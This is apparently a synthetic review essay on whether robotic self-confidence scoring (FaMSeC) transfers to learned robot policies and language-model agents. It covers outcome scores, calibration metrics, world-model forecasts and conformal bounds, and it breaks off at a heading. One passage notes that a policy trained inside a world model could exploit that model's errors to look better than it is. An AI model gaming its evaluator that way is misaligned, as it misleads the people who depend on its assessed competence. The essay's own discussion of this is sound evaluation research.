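# Whether robotic self-confidence frameworks transfer to learned policies and language-model agents

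## Self-confidence scores for planners, and agents without a planner's parts

Machine self-confidence is an autonomous system's assessment of its own ability to do an assigned task to a given standard. The idea comes from robotics. Someone who sends out a delivery robot or a search drone has to decide beforehand whether to give it the job, and usually knows little about its software. A sound estimate by the machine of its own limits would make that decision easier.

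Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) is a framework for producing such estimates that Nisar Ahmed's engineering group at the University of Colorado Boulder has worked on since 2016. It consists of five scores, each calculated from a different part of the machine's decision-making software. The group designed the scores for planners, which are programs that search an explicit model of the world for a good course of action. Many of the agents people now delegate work to have no separate model or search procedure to examine. Examples include neural networks that turn camera images straight into motor commands and language models that repair software by calling tools. Whether FaMSeC is useful for these agents depends on what inputs its scores need and whether anything in the agents can replace those inputs.

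Israelsen and Ahmed (2017), in *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right*, take three terms for misplaced trust in machines from earlier work on automation: misuse is over-reliance, disuse is leaving a capable system idle or switching it off too soon, and abuse is deploying it where it does not belong. Their remedy is the algorithmic assurance, which is any property or report of an autonomous system that helps a user trust it to the right degree, such as an explanation of a decision or a self-confidence score. They advise designers to judge an assurance by how people then use the machine, rather than by how much trust they report. They cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance raised the trust that people reported without a matching change in their use of the system.

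Human experts wrote the confidence levels for the earliest machine self-confidence displays in advance, which worked only for situations they foresaw. FaMSeC replaces their entries with quantities that the software already produces while it plans. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, compare FaMSeC's aim to that of a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for estimating something like a vehicle's position from noisy sensors. The filter also computes how far off each estimate is likely to be, and engineers can check that figure against real errors. FaMSeC is meant to provide a similarly checkable self-report for a whole decision process.

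### The doughnut truck

One example runs through the main account of the framework, by Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*. An autonomous truck has to carry doughnuts across a road network to a destination. A motorcycle gang roams the same roads and will steal the cargo if it meets the truck. Roadside sensors give some indication of where the gang is. A human dispatcher, who has no control over the truck and no detailed knowledge of it, decides before departure whether the run goes ahead. (An earlier paper, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, has a robot vehicle escorting a VIP past a pursuer, which is the same problem in different dress.)

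The truck's software represents the job as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four ingredients:

- The states, S. Here a state is the position of the truck together with the position of the gang.
- The actions, A: go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put.
- The transition model, T. For each state and action it gives the probability of every possible next state. In some of the simulations the truck reaches the junction it steers for with probability 0.7 and otherwise ends up at a different neighbouring one. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action and not on how the truck got there.
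- The reward, R, a number for each step that expresses what the designers want. In the example the truck loses 100 for every step on the road, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it and gains 1,000 on reaching the goal.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The solver is the algorithm that takes the MDP and returns a policy. One kind, value iteration, sweeps through every combination of state and action until its estimates settle, and it finds the optimal policy. This takes too long for large problems, so planners often use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures from only the current state and returns an approximate policy that improves with computing time. All this assumes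 that the sensors locate the gang reliably. If they do not, the software has to plan over probabilities of where the gang might be, a harder problem called a partially observable MDP.

To judge whether the truck is good enough, an evaluator must also supply a competency standard, the level of performance against which a self-assessment is made. The dispatcher, the bakery's owner and a city official will have different standards, such as a delivery time, a share of successful runs, a tolerable fraction of damaged doughnuts or a number of police complaints. In the simplest case that Israelsen and colleagues work through, the standard is a total reward of zero. With the numbers above, a truck that arrives after ten steps on the road collects 1,000 − 10 × 100 = 0, so the standard amounts to reaching the goal within ten steps and without capture.

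Israelsen and colleagues give several reasons why a planner needs an outside standard even though it already has a reward function. Designers adjust rewards until the behaviour looks right, and they could rescale every reward without changing what the truck does, so the totals mean little to a dispatcher. The value V(s) is also only an average, so it hides the difference between a truck that always does passably and one that either does very well or gets robbed. An outside standard also stays the same while designers tune the planner.

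Self-confidence in the FaMSeC sense differs from a probability of success. A truck might be very likely to succeed but arrive at the last permissible moment in every successful run. Israelsen and colleagues argue that an engineer would hesitate to call that design sound, because small errors in the model would turn those successes into failures. The main form of the outcome score therefore accounts for both how often the predicted runs meet the standard and by how much they beat or miss it.

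### Five scores and the parts they draw on

The framework splits the assessment according to where in the planner something could go wrong. The last column of the table gives the behaviour the designers wanted from each score. They described this behaviour using hypothetical variations on the truck's task before calculating any scores.

| Score | Question | Part of the planner that supplies the input | Change to the truck's task that should lower it |
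|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Did the software turn the user's wishes into the right task? | The step that converts instructions into an MDP, above all into a reward function | The dispatcher's instructions leave the reward function uncertain |
| Model validity | Are the planner's models good enough proxies for the real world? | The transition model and the data behind it | A coarser division of time and space in the transition model |
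| Solver quality | Do the solver's approximations suit this task and this model? | The solver and the policy it returns | Fewer simulated futures for the tree search |
| Outcome assessment | Does the spread of possible results meet the standard? | The predicted results of following the policy | A compulsory stop far from the goal, or a tighter deadline |
| Past experience | What does the record of the same or similar tasks suggest? | The log of earlier runs | A first attempt, or bad results on the same roads |

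Outcome assessment covers what the agent can achieve, and the other four factors cover how it goes about it. Israelsen and colleagues (2018) illustrate the difference with an athlete. A very capable player may know that the score makes a win almost impossible, which corresponds to high solver quality with a poor outcome assessment. A weak and naive player may misjudge the chances, so the outcome assessment is of little use unless we know how good the player is. Similarly, a dispatcher who learns only that a run will probably fail cannot tell whether the road network makes success nearly impossible or the truck's computer needed another minute to plan, and the two call for different responses.

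Of the five factors, only outcome assessment and solver quality have calculations worked out in detail. Israelsen and Ahmed wrote in 2022 that they had studied these two on the assumption that the others were ideal, as if the software understood the user perfectly and the model described the task perfectly. The 2024 account suggests candidate methods for the other three. Statistical tests of fit could compare the transition model with logged runs, and methods that infer a person's preferences from behaviour could check whether the reward function matches what the user wants. But intent alignment also depends on whether the chosen states and actions cover everything the user cares about, and the account names no technique for checking that. So any claim that FaMSeC carries over to new kinds of agent can build on worked-out methods for two factors, but only on well-posed questions for the other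 three.

### What a learned policy and a language-model agent have instead

A learned policy is a neural network trained to map observations to actions, with no explicit planning step. It has two of the planner's parts, the policy itself and a set of actions, such as joint movements for a robot arm. Its input is an observation, such as a camera image, and whatever serves as a state is spread across the network's internal activations without labels. It has no transition model to inspect. Model-free reinforcement learning, for example, adjusts the network by trial and error without building one. A reward function may have shaped the training, but the finished network does not contain it, and a network that learned by imitating human demonstrations may never have had one. The nearest thing to a solver is the training run, which ended before deployment.

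The outcome score needs predicted results, and a policy can't be run forward to produce them without a transition model. That model can be built separately. *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (2022) uses a world model, learned from recorded trajectories, that predicts what will happen next given the present state and an action. Solver quality is harder to carry over because it rates a component that no longer runs.

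A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that fix faults in software. Such an agent has a description of the fault, a repository of code to search and read, a growing trajectory of its own steps and eventually a proposed patch. All of this is text, so the text so far serves as the state. The actions are tool calls, which are also text, and no one could list them all in advance. The task is described in words, without a numerical reward. There is no separate solver, because the same network produces both the reasoning and the next action. The agent may write out a plan, but the plan is just more text, and nothing guarantees that later steps will follow it.

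A user can ask a language model in plain words how likely it is to succeed, which isn't possible with a planner or a learned policy. The model's answer, a probability of success written as text, is its stated confidence. Kaddour and colleagues define the quantity to be estimated as the probability that an agent built on model M succeeds at task t, given the information available at the time of asking. That information may be only the task description and read access to the code, or it may include half a trajectory or the finished patch. The estimate is not always a self-assessment, since in their experiments a second agent running on the same underlying model judges the chances of the agent that does the work.

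A language model's stated confidence is less informative than the truck planner's scores. The planner's scores come from simulations and comparisons that an engineer can rerun and dispute, whereas the language model gives a number without showing how it was derived. A single number like 0.8 treats the competency standard as pass or fail, so it doesn't show by how much the standard might be met or missed. It also doesn't show whether the doubt concerns the instructions, the code base or the model's own ability.

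### How far the designers expect the framework to reach

Israelsen and colleagues make two statements about generality that are in tension. Early in the 2024 account, they write that their focus on MDPs does not rule out other kinds of agent, so long as those agents supply the same essential components. A footnote adds, "This is not a high bar in our opinion". They reason that the components are fundamental to most decision-making algorithms. They also list successful adaptations to partially observable problems, to reinforcement learning agents that learn a model, and to a robotic motion planner that does not use an MDP.

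The second statement is in the limitations section, where Israelsen and colleagues concede that their versions of outcome assessment and solver quality rely heavily on full predictions of how a task will turn out. They also concede that such predictions are much harder to obtain in model-free settings, where many learned policies are trained.

The two statements are compatible only because the first is conditional. The general framework, in which an agent acts in some context and an evaluator compares outcomes to a standard, fits almost anything, including a language-model agent, but the calculations require more. In the adaptations that the designers cite, the agent is still a planner or a learner that keeps a model to run forward. These adaptations show that the calculations are easy to extend to planners and similar agents, but not whether they can be extended to model-free ones.

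FaMSeC also assesses only decision-making and takes perception for granted, a limitation that matters more for the newer agents than it did for the truck. Israelsen and colleagues note that this fits the common practice of designing sensing, reasoning and acting as separate stages, but an end-to-end policy does not have those stages. When a robot arm guided by camera images drops a cup, it may have misjudged where the cup was or chosen a poor grip, and the network outputs the same movement either way. None of the five scores covers perception errors, and these can't be assumed away in a system that doesn't separate them from decision errors.

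### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score from any kind of agent can be good in two ways, and it can be good in one way without being good in the other.

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks and succeed on the same six. Agent A reports a confidence of 0.6 on every task. Agent B reports 0.98 on the six tasks it completes and 0.92 on the four it fails.

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities match observed success rates. When A's confidence is 0.6, the task succeeds six times in ten. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is computed by sorting tasks into bins by confidence, commonly ten of equal width, and averaging each bin's gap between average confidence and success rate, weighted by the number of tasks in the bin. A's ECE is 0. All of B's confidence scores fall in the top bin, where the average confidence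 is 0.956 and the success rate is 0.6, so B's ECE is 0.356.

Agent B, though, discriminates perfectly. Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. Its measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simpler meaning than its name suggests. Pick one success and one failure at random. AUROC is the chance that the success has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

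AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ P(p⁺ = p⁻)

where p⁺ is the confidence on a success and p⁻ the confidence on a failure. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) applies the same formula to language-model agents, with feasible and blocked tasks in place of successes and failures. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. B has all of them in the right order and scores 1. A has 24 ties and scores 0.5, which is chance. If B had given one of its failures 0.99, six pairs would have come out wrong and its AUROC would have dropped to 18/24, or 0.75.

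From A's reports, a dispatcher can forecast that about six runs in ten will succeed, but can't tell which four to cancel. B's reports would let the dispatcher pick out exactly the six that will succeed, if someone had worked out from earlier runs that the dividing line is about 0.95. A dispatcher who takes B's 0.92 at face value approves all ten runs, and four of them fail.

The Brier score, a third common measure, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. The score can mislead because it combines calibration and discrimination. A scores 0.24 and B scores 0.339, so A does better even though its reports cannot sort good tasks from bad.

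Calibration is also easier to repair afterwards than the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports on 554 placements by OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1, of which 296 (53%) were correct. The confidence computed from the model's output probabilities averaged 0.973. Rescaling with a single constant lowered the average to 0.531 and cut the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157. It did not make the scores better at separating right placements from wrong ones. The AUROC went from 0.644 to 0.623, a change that was indistinguishable from zero in the paper's own resampling test. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), stated confidence was consistently above the observed success rate for all three methods compared. The paper concludes that these figures are useful for ranking but must be recalibrated before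 they can be treated as probabilities.

These measures also apply to planners, with some care. The outcome score runs from −1 to 1 and is not a probability, though a version for tasks with a yes-or-no result converts to one. Israelsen and colleagues point to work that used the Brier score to validate outcome assessments, and they stress that a good result is not evidence of skill. For example, if the gang catches a truck nine times in ten and its forecast chance of success is 0.1, the forecast is well calibrated even though the truck performs badly.

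### Three meanings of transfer

Whether FaMSeC transfers to learned policies and language-model agents is really three questions, and evidence for one does not settle the others.

The formulas might carry over, which is the weakest sense of transfer and the easiest to check. The outcome score needs little more than a set of results and a threshold, and its calculation is the same whether the results come from a planner's simulations, a learned world model or a log of real runs. If the inputs can be found, the test is whether the resulting score is calibrated and whether it discriminates.

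The separation into factors might carry over, but that is a stricter requirement, because each score should respond mainly to its own part of the agent. With the truck, an engineer can test this by reducing the number of simulated futures and seeing whether the solver-quality score falls. A network whose perception, model and choice of action were trained together has no equivalent setting to change. A language model will write five scores if asked, but that alone does not show that they rest on five different sources of information. Some overlap between scores is normal even in a planner, where a solver that stops too early can push the outcome score to its minimum on an easy map.

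Transfer could also mean that the report stays useful to its user, so that a person who sees it delegates better than one who does not. Transfer in the other two senses does not guarantee this, nor does it seem necessary. An outcome score calculated correctly from a poor world model would lead a dispatcher to send trucks to the gang. A stated confidence with no factors behind it and a high ECE could still improve the dispatcher's choices if it ranked the runs well and the dispatcher knew what threshold to use.

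## Predicting outcomes by simulating a learned policy

Outcome assessment needs predicted results, which a learned policy can produce by acting in a simulated environment. Roboticists first used ordinary simulators for this and later used world models learned from data. By 2026, several groups had checked such predictions against the performance of real robots.

### From rollouts to a score

To compute the score as Israelsen and colleagues define it, the evaluator chooses a quantity z that measures how well a run went, with higher values better, and sets a standard z*. The agent's software simulates the task many times from the same starting conditions, following the policy each time, and records z for every rollout. In the doughnut-truck example z is the total reward, and one illustration uses 10,000 rollouts. The software then takes two averages over all N rollouts:

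UPM = (1/N) Σ max(zᵢ − z*, 0)

LPM = (1/N) Σ max(z* − zᵢ, 0)

The upper partial moment (UPM) is the average excess over the standard, and a rollout that misses the standard adds zero to it. The lower partial moment (LPM) is the average shortfall, and a rollout that beats the standard adds zero to that. The outcome score combines them:

I_O = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

It is −1 when every rollout falls short, 1 when every rollout beats the standard, and 0 when excess and shortfall balance.

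If the standard is 0 and ten rollouts give six results of +1 and four of −1, UPM is 0.6, LPM is 0.4 and the score is 0.2. If the four bad results are −9 instead, the chance of meeting the standard is still 60%, so a dispatcher given only that figure couldn't tell the two jobs apart. But LPM rises to 3.6 and the score drops to (0.6 − 3.6) / (0.6 + 3.6), or about −0.71.

Many tasks have no margin to measure, because the robot either puts the cup on the shelf or doesn't. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, set the standard at 0.5, and let p be the share of rollouts that succeed. Then UPM is p/2, LPM is (1 − p)/2, and the score is 2p − 1, which is just the probability of success on a different scale. If the standard is 0.9 instead, a 60% chance of success scores −0.71, because each failure weighs nine times as much as each success. That weighting may be useful, but p is still the only information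 the rollouts provide. For yes-or-no tasks, Israelsen and colleagues suggest replacing the margins with the odds, p/(1 − p), which lead to the same score of 2p − 1.

Even with real margins, a dispatcher can't tell from the score alone how likely a job is to fail. A job with a 90% chance of +1 and a 10% chance of −3 scores 0.5, and so does a job with a 10% chance of +27 and a 90% chance of −1. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of ambiguity, and one of their remedies is to compute the score for a range of standards to show how quickly confidence falls as the standard rises. A simpler precaution is to print the probability of success next to the score.

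### Running the policy without a planner

These formulas do not depend on how the policy picks its actions. The method needs a simulator, a policy that can run in it, and a way to determine the result.

*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) tested self-assessment by simulation on policies from Q-learning, a model-free method that learns the value of each action in each state. A simulated robot had to carry cargo to one of three goals across a 50-by-50 grid with craters and dust. The researchers trained one policy per goal on an empty grid, so the policies never learned to cope with obstacles. They then scored each policy by running it in a copy of the environment that contained the obstacles on the robot's map, and the robot set off for the goal with the highest score. Across 100 attempts per condition, it made significantly more deliveries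 than a robot that picked goals at random. In another condition, the researchers moved the obstacles ten time steps into the trip without updating the map, and a robot that recomputed the score after surprising observations did better than one that relied on the score from before departure.

This is a clear example of outcome assessment for an agent with no planner, and an easy one because the copy had exactly the right rules of motion and could be wrong only about where the obstacles were.

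Conlon, Acharya and colleagues applied the score to a small uncrewed aircraft in *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The agent learned its model of the world with a neural network, and they assessed whether the aircraft could hold a given altitude and keep its sensor on a single target area. Their fuller study, *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (2025), gave a simulated aircraft 60 seconds to visit as many of six targets as it could.

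The team replaced total reward, which means little to users, with results that a supervisor would recognise, namely the battery charge left at the end, the time to the first target and the number of targets visited. They sorted each kind of result into ranked whole-number classes and changed the sums slightly:

UPM = Σ (z − z* + 1) P(z), over all z ≥ z*

LPM = Σ (z* − z) P(z), over all z < z*

The extra 1 gives credit to a run that only just meets the standard. The team ran 25 rollouts in Gazebo, a robotics simulator, for each of two wind conditions. In calm air, the aircraft visited three targets almost every time. With a standard of three targets, UPM is 1, LPM is 0 and the score is 1. With a standard of four, the score is −1. In a wind of about 7 metres per second, the aircraft visited between zero and four targets, and the score for three targets was near zero. The predicted final battery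 charge averaged 52% in calm air and 27% in the wind, so the score for finishing with at least 40% left was high in calm air and very low in the wind.

The scores moved with the wind in the expected direction, but the study provides little evidence of their accuracy. Conlon and colleagues reported no Brier score and compared one set of simulated flights with another. Twenty-five rollouts is a small sample. An aircraft that fails 11% of the time would complete 25 rollouts without a failure about one time in twenty, and would then score a perfect 1. The aircraft also relied on planning, since it chose each action by searching through sequences in its learned model.

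*Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* did test accuracy. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed replaced the simulator with a world model that carries a memory from step to step and draws a random sample at each step, so repeated forecasts from one starting point differ as real runs would. They trained it on trajectories of random actions, so it was not tied to a particular task. For each run, the model received only the starting state as a real observation and generated the rest while the agent acted inside it.

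They tried this on two standard simulated problems. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and in Pusher, a two-jointed arm has to push a ball to a target. Each world model made 1,000 forecasts per problem.

| World model | Brier score, CartPole | Brier score, Pusher |
|---|---|---|
| With memory and random sampling | 0.145 | 0.088 |
| Random sampling only | 0.218 | 0.199 |
| Memory only | 0.312 | 0.162 |

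A constant forecast of 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25, so the best model was clearly informative on both problems. The memory-only model gives the same forecast on every rollout, so it can predict only certain success or certain failure, and its Brier score equals its error rate. It was wrong on 48.5% of runs when the researchers added noise to the cart's actions. In one variant of Pusher, they varied the arm's strength without giving the model that information. The best model still scored 0.060, so a world model can handle a hidden variable when its training data contain enough examples of the variable's effects.

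The experiments used small environments, with four state variables in CartPole and twelve in Pusher, and the agent was again a planner.

### Video world models and robot foundation policies

A robot foundation policy is a large network, trained on data from many tasks and often many robots, that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Twelve numbers are not enough to describe the camera images, so the world models that researchers now pair with these policies generate video. The policy receives a frame and outputs some actions, the world model generates the frames that should follow, and the policy acts again on those. At the end, a person or another network watches the video and judges whether the robot did the job.

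Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *PrimeSim* one of the closest matches between predicted and measured success rates. They took eight versions of a policy called OpenVLA-OFT whose success rates in a conventional physics simulator ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. Each version attempted ten tasks from a total of 300 starting states, once in the physics simulator and once in the world model, where a small image classifier judged success. PrimeSim ranked the eight versions correctly, and its predicted success rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average and 7.0 at most.

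A reference world model, which the researchers had adapted to the same family of tasks, was off by 8.3 points on average. Most of the error came from the three strongest policies, whose true success rates of 79%, 82% and 85% it underestimated by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points, so a dispatcher who relied on it would leave capable robots idle. Davies and colleagues remark that such a model is of little use for choosing between good policies.

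That experiment compared its predictions with results from another simulator. *DreamTrue* (2026) did the same for four policies on two-armed tasks, as did *RoboScape* (2025) in an early test on successive training checkpoints of one policy. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), *PlayWorld* (2026), *Physical Canvas* (2026) and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared predictions with results from real robots, and *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) used published success rates from real robots. In the table, r is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual success, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line.

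| Study | Policies and tasks | Yardstick | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues | Eight versions of one policy, ten tasks | Simulator, 300 runs per policy | r = 0.99, average gap 2.8 points |
| *DreamTrue* | Four policies, three tasks at two difficulties | Simulator | Average gap 7.1 points, against 12.9 for a baseline |
| *RoboScape* | Checkpoints of one policy, one task | Simulator, 100 runs per checkpoint | r = 0.953 |
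| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six foundation policies | Real robots, 90 sessions per policy | r = 0.983 |
| *PlayWorld* | Policies with varied designs and tasks | Real robots, 20 runs per policy | r = 0.877 |
| *Physical Canvas* | Three policies, four tasks | Real robots, three batches of 20 scenes per pairing | Average r = 0.885, or 0.602 without one training signal |
| *Persistent Robot World Models* | Three policies, three tasks | Real robots, five runs per pairing | Better r than a baseline, but both too optimistic |
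| *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* | Three policies, 17 tasks | Published real-robot rates | Right order for some world models, reversed for others |

The main metric reported is usually the correlation between predicted and real success rates, and *GigaWorld-1* (2026) makes it the formal target for a world model that evaluates policies. It is the wrong target for outcome assessment. Suppose three policies really succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time and a world model predicts 50%, 70% and 90%. The correlation is 1, but every forecast is 30 points too high. These forecasts are good enough for a developer choosing which checkpoint to keep, but a dispatcher comparing one robot with a fixed standard needs the predicted success rate to be accurate. The reference model in the PrimeSim test had a correlation of 0.91 despite its large errors on the best policies.

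The errors often overestimate success, which is the dangerous direction. In *DreamTrue*, the baseline's videos showed completed tasks after grasps that had failed. The line fitted to its predictions was 0.919x + 0.087, where x is the true success rate, so it implies a success rate of almost 9% for a policy that never succeeds. Extra training on faithfulness to the robot's actions brought the line close to the diagonal. *PlayWorld* includes examples of the same fault in other world models. A plausible explanation is that robot datasets consist largely of successful demonstrations, so the models have rarely seen a missed grasp and tend to generate a success.

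The number of real runs also matters. If a policy succeeds about half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate is 22 percentage points with five real runs, 11 with 20, and about 5 with 90 sessions. Five real runs are therefore too few to treat a ten-point gap between the predicted and measured rates as evidence against a world model, or a close match as much evidence for it.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports the strongest of the results checked against real robots, but its world model had an easier problem than a dispatcher faces. The model received the first image of each session and the policy's sequence of actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the resulting video. Before a real job, the policy still has to generate those actions by reacting to the world model's own frames, and a small error in a frame can lead to a different action. The tests of PrimeSim and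 the 17-task comparison did run in this closed loop. In the 17-task comparison, when the researchers cut the computation to two sampling steps per prediction, a policy called Octo scored higher than one called OpenVLA in some of the world models, the reverse of their order on real robots.

### The average run and the next run

All these figures concern a policy's success rate over many scenes, but the dispatcher is about to send one robot on one job.

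A world model can predict a policy's success rate correctly without predicting which jobs will succeed. If a policy succeeds on 60 of 100 scenes and the world model also shows 60 successes but scatters them at random, the two rates match exactly, but the model is correct on only about 52 scenes. Its forecasts would be useless for deciding which jobs to cancel. The Brier scores for CartPole and Pusher don't have this weakness, because Acharya, Russell and Ahmed forecast each starting condition separately and checked each forecast. Similar scores for single scenes would show much more about outcome assessment for foundation policies than another correlation across six or eight policies.

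*WorldFailBench* (2026) is a benchmark that compares how often each type of failure occurs in a world model and in a reference environment. It also checks whether the world model reproduces drops in a policy's real success rate between nearby conditions, and the size of those drops. This second test is close to what a dispatcher needs, since it concerns the point where a job stops being safe to assign. The tasks include two families of simulated manipulation tasks and real tasks on a humanoid robot.

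Nearly all of these studies record only success or failure, so the score they could support is 2p − 1. They mostly lack the margins that separate FaMSeC's outcome score from a plain probability. However, *PlayWorld* compares the predicted mix of failure types with the real mix, and *Persistent Robot World Models* measures progress through a task. An evaluator could restore the margins by ranking such outcomes, for example placing a dropped cup below a cup left on the table, and applying the formula from the aircraft study.

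### Where the forecasts fail

Errors in a rollout accumulate because the world model generates each stretch of video from the previous one. If each three-second stretch has a 2% chance of containing a mistake that changes the outcome, about a third of one-minute rollouts (20 stretches) will contain such a mistake.

Davies and colleagues measured how much picture quality falls over a rollout, using held-out recordings of 61 to 105 seconds. Their measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, on which a fall of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error per pixel. A version of PrimeSim trained only on short clips lost 18.3 decibels between the first and last stretch of each rollout. Training on whole episodes cut the drop to 8.4 decibels, and a memory that keeps the opening scene and a sparse record of later ones cut it to 6.0, which is still about a fourfold growth in error. Picture quality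 is only a proxy for predicting success, since a blurred wall doesn't affect whether the robot picks up a cup. But the evidence that PrimeSim predicts success comes from one suite of manipulation tasks, and it may not hold for jobs that last several minutes.

Longer jobs also take longer to simulate. On one graphics processor, PrimeSim generates about ten frames per second for each camera view. Its training video has the same frame rate, so it simulates at roughly the speed of the real robot. Running 25 one-minute rollouts one after another would take about 25 minutes.

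Situations outside the training data are harder to guard against, because the video may look normal. Davies and colleagues tested PrimeSim on a new dataset with a familiar robot but different rooms, garments and camera positions. The arms still moved as commanded, but once there was a lot of contact, the cloth stopped moving as the actions should have made it move. Another 200 training steps on the new data recovered most of the lost accuracy. A team that moves a robot to a new building therefore needs some recordings from that building before it can trust the forecasts.

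The outcome score does not account for any of this because it treats the predicted spread of results as the true one. A confidently wrong world model therefore produces a confident score. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed's generative model covers randomness it can learn from data, such as motor noise. They left uncertainty about the model itself, which matters most in unfamiliar conditions, to future work. FaMSeC assigns that problem to a separate score for model validity.

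A policy trained inside the world model used to assess it could learn to exploit the model's mistakes and look better there than it is. Davies and colleagues trained a policy for 200 steps inside PrimeSim, and its success rate in the physics simulator rose from 61.7% to 73.2%. PrimeSim's own estimates were 60.1% and 71.9%, so they did not overstate the policy's success rate. But the training was deliberately short, and longer training would give the policy more chances to find such mistakes.

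"Self-confidence" may be the wrong name for a model-free policy's score. The doughnut truck's forecast of its chances comes from the same model that guides its driving. If an outside team builds a video model to forecast what a robot arm will do, the arm's own network contributes only its actions. The forecast may be more accurate than a self-report, and a dispatcher would have no reason to mind. But it is an outside assessment, and whoever deploys the policy has to train, store and update a second large network.

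### Bounds from recorded runs

Conformal prediction can correct for an unreliable simulator without improving the simulator, provided logs are available. It uses past forecasting errors to set a margin with a known chance of being wide enough to contain the actual outcome. *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories* (Dietterich and Hostetler, 2022) uses this method to build intervals for the behaviour of a fixed policy on an MDP.

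The truck's operators might have 99 earlier runs, each with a forecast and an actual total reward. They subtract the actual reward from the forecast for each run, sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 95th, say 300. If the next run comes from the same mix of conditions as the logged ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is a 95% chance that its forecast is too high by no more than 300. Subtracting 300 from tomorrow's forecast of 400 gives a lower bound of 100, which meets the dispatcher's standard of 0.

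The guarantee holds even if the world model forecasts poorly, but large errors raise the 95th value so much that few jobs meet the standard. The guarantee does require tomorrow's conditions to resemble those in the log. If the motorcycle gang changes its habits or engineers update the policy, the old errors no longer apply.

The 95% is also an average over all runs, so it might be 99% on quiet roads and 70% in the gang's own district. If a dispatcher sends out only the trucks whose bound clears the standard, those runs have the most favourable forecasts, and more than 5% of those forecasts are likely to be overestimates. More refined versions of the method reduce this problem by grouping similar runs, but they need enough logged runs in every group.

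### Simulating tools and websites

A language-model agent receives mostly text in response to its actions, such as command output, web pages or error messages. Applying the same procedure to it requires a source of these responses and a way to judge the final result.

For some jobs no simulation is necessary. An agent that repairs software works on a repository, and an engineer can copy the repository, run the agent ten times on ten copies and count how many of the patches pass the tests. These rollouts happen in the real environment, so they have no model error. But they take ten times as much computation as the job itself, and afterwards the user has ten finished patches and could keep one that works, so a forecast adds little. Forecasting this way is worthwhile when the real action is hard to undo, as with a change to a live database that the agent can rehearse on a copy. Even then, the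 score only measures how often the agent passes the tests, which may be much weaker than what the user wants.

Other environments can't be copied. An agent that books flights, for example, deals with an airline's website, a payment system and perhaps a person who answers emails. A rollout would need a language model to write their responses, much as a video model generates the frames for a robot.

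Simulated websites can have the same faults as the robot world models. Just as a robot world model might show a completed task after a failed grasp, a simulated website might accept every form and print a booking reference when the real site would have rejected the card. A wrong price on the second page affects every later step. Outcomes also depend on facts that language skill can't supply, such as whether the Tuesday flight has seats left. For outcome assessment, the simulated flight only has to be full about as often as real ones are. The Pusher test with the hidden arm strength shows that a model can learn such frequencies from records of what happened, which for websites would be logs of real sessions.

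Language models add a difficulty that the robot experiments didn't have. A video model and a robot policy are usually different networks with different errors. If one language model plays both the agent and the website, a mistake about how a booking system works affects both. The agent will enter the date in the wrong format, the simulated site will accept it, and all the rollouts will succeed. The score would then be highest on some of the jobs where the agent is most wrong. Using a different model to simulate the website would help, though models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes.

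The robot studies don't show whether the simulated replies are good enough, but they do suggest an experiment to find out. Several agents of different ability would attempt the same few hundred tasks on real or faithfully copied websites and again with simulated replies, and the researchers would compare each agent's success rates in the two settings. They would then score the simulation's task-level forecasts with the Brier score and AUROC, and compare them with the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to succeed, which requires no rollouts. Because the simulation takes dozens of complete runs, it is worth building only if it forecasts better than that single estimate.

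## Asking a language-model agent for its chance of success

One prompt is enough to get a stated confidence from a language model. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed models a programming problem and asked how likely they were to solve it correctly in a single attempt. They warned the models that failing after a positive prediction would be a very costly mistake, and asked for only a percentage.

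The percentage the agent reports replaces the whole calculation behind the outcome score. The model doesn't simulate outcomes, and whether anything inside the network supports the number is a separate question. The agent gets no standard beyond the word "success", which in most of these experiments means that a program passes a set of hidden tests, so a user who would accept a partial fix gets the same number as one who needs a perfect fix.

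The two can still go on one scale, because the outcome score for a yes-or-no task reduces to 2p − 1, where p is the probability of success. This is also the average value in dollars, p − (1 − p), of a contract that pays a dollar for success and costs a dollar for failure. A stated confidence of 73% gives a score of 0.46, or an expected gain of 46 cents, and any confidence below 50% gives an expected loss.

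### Before, during and after the work

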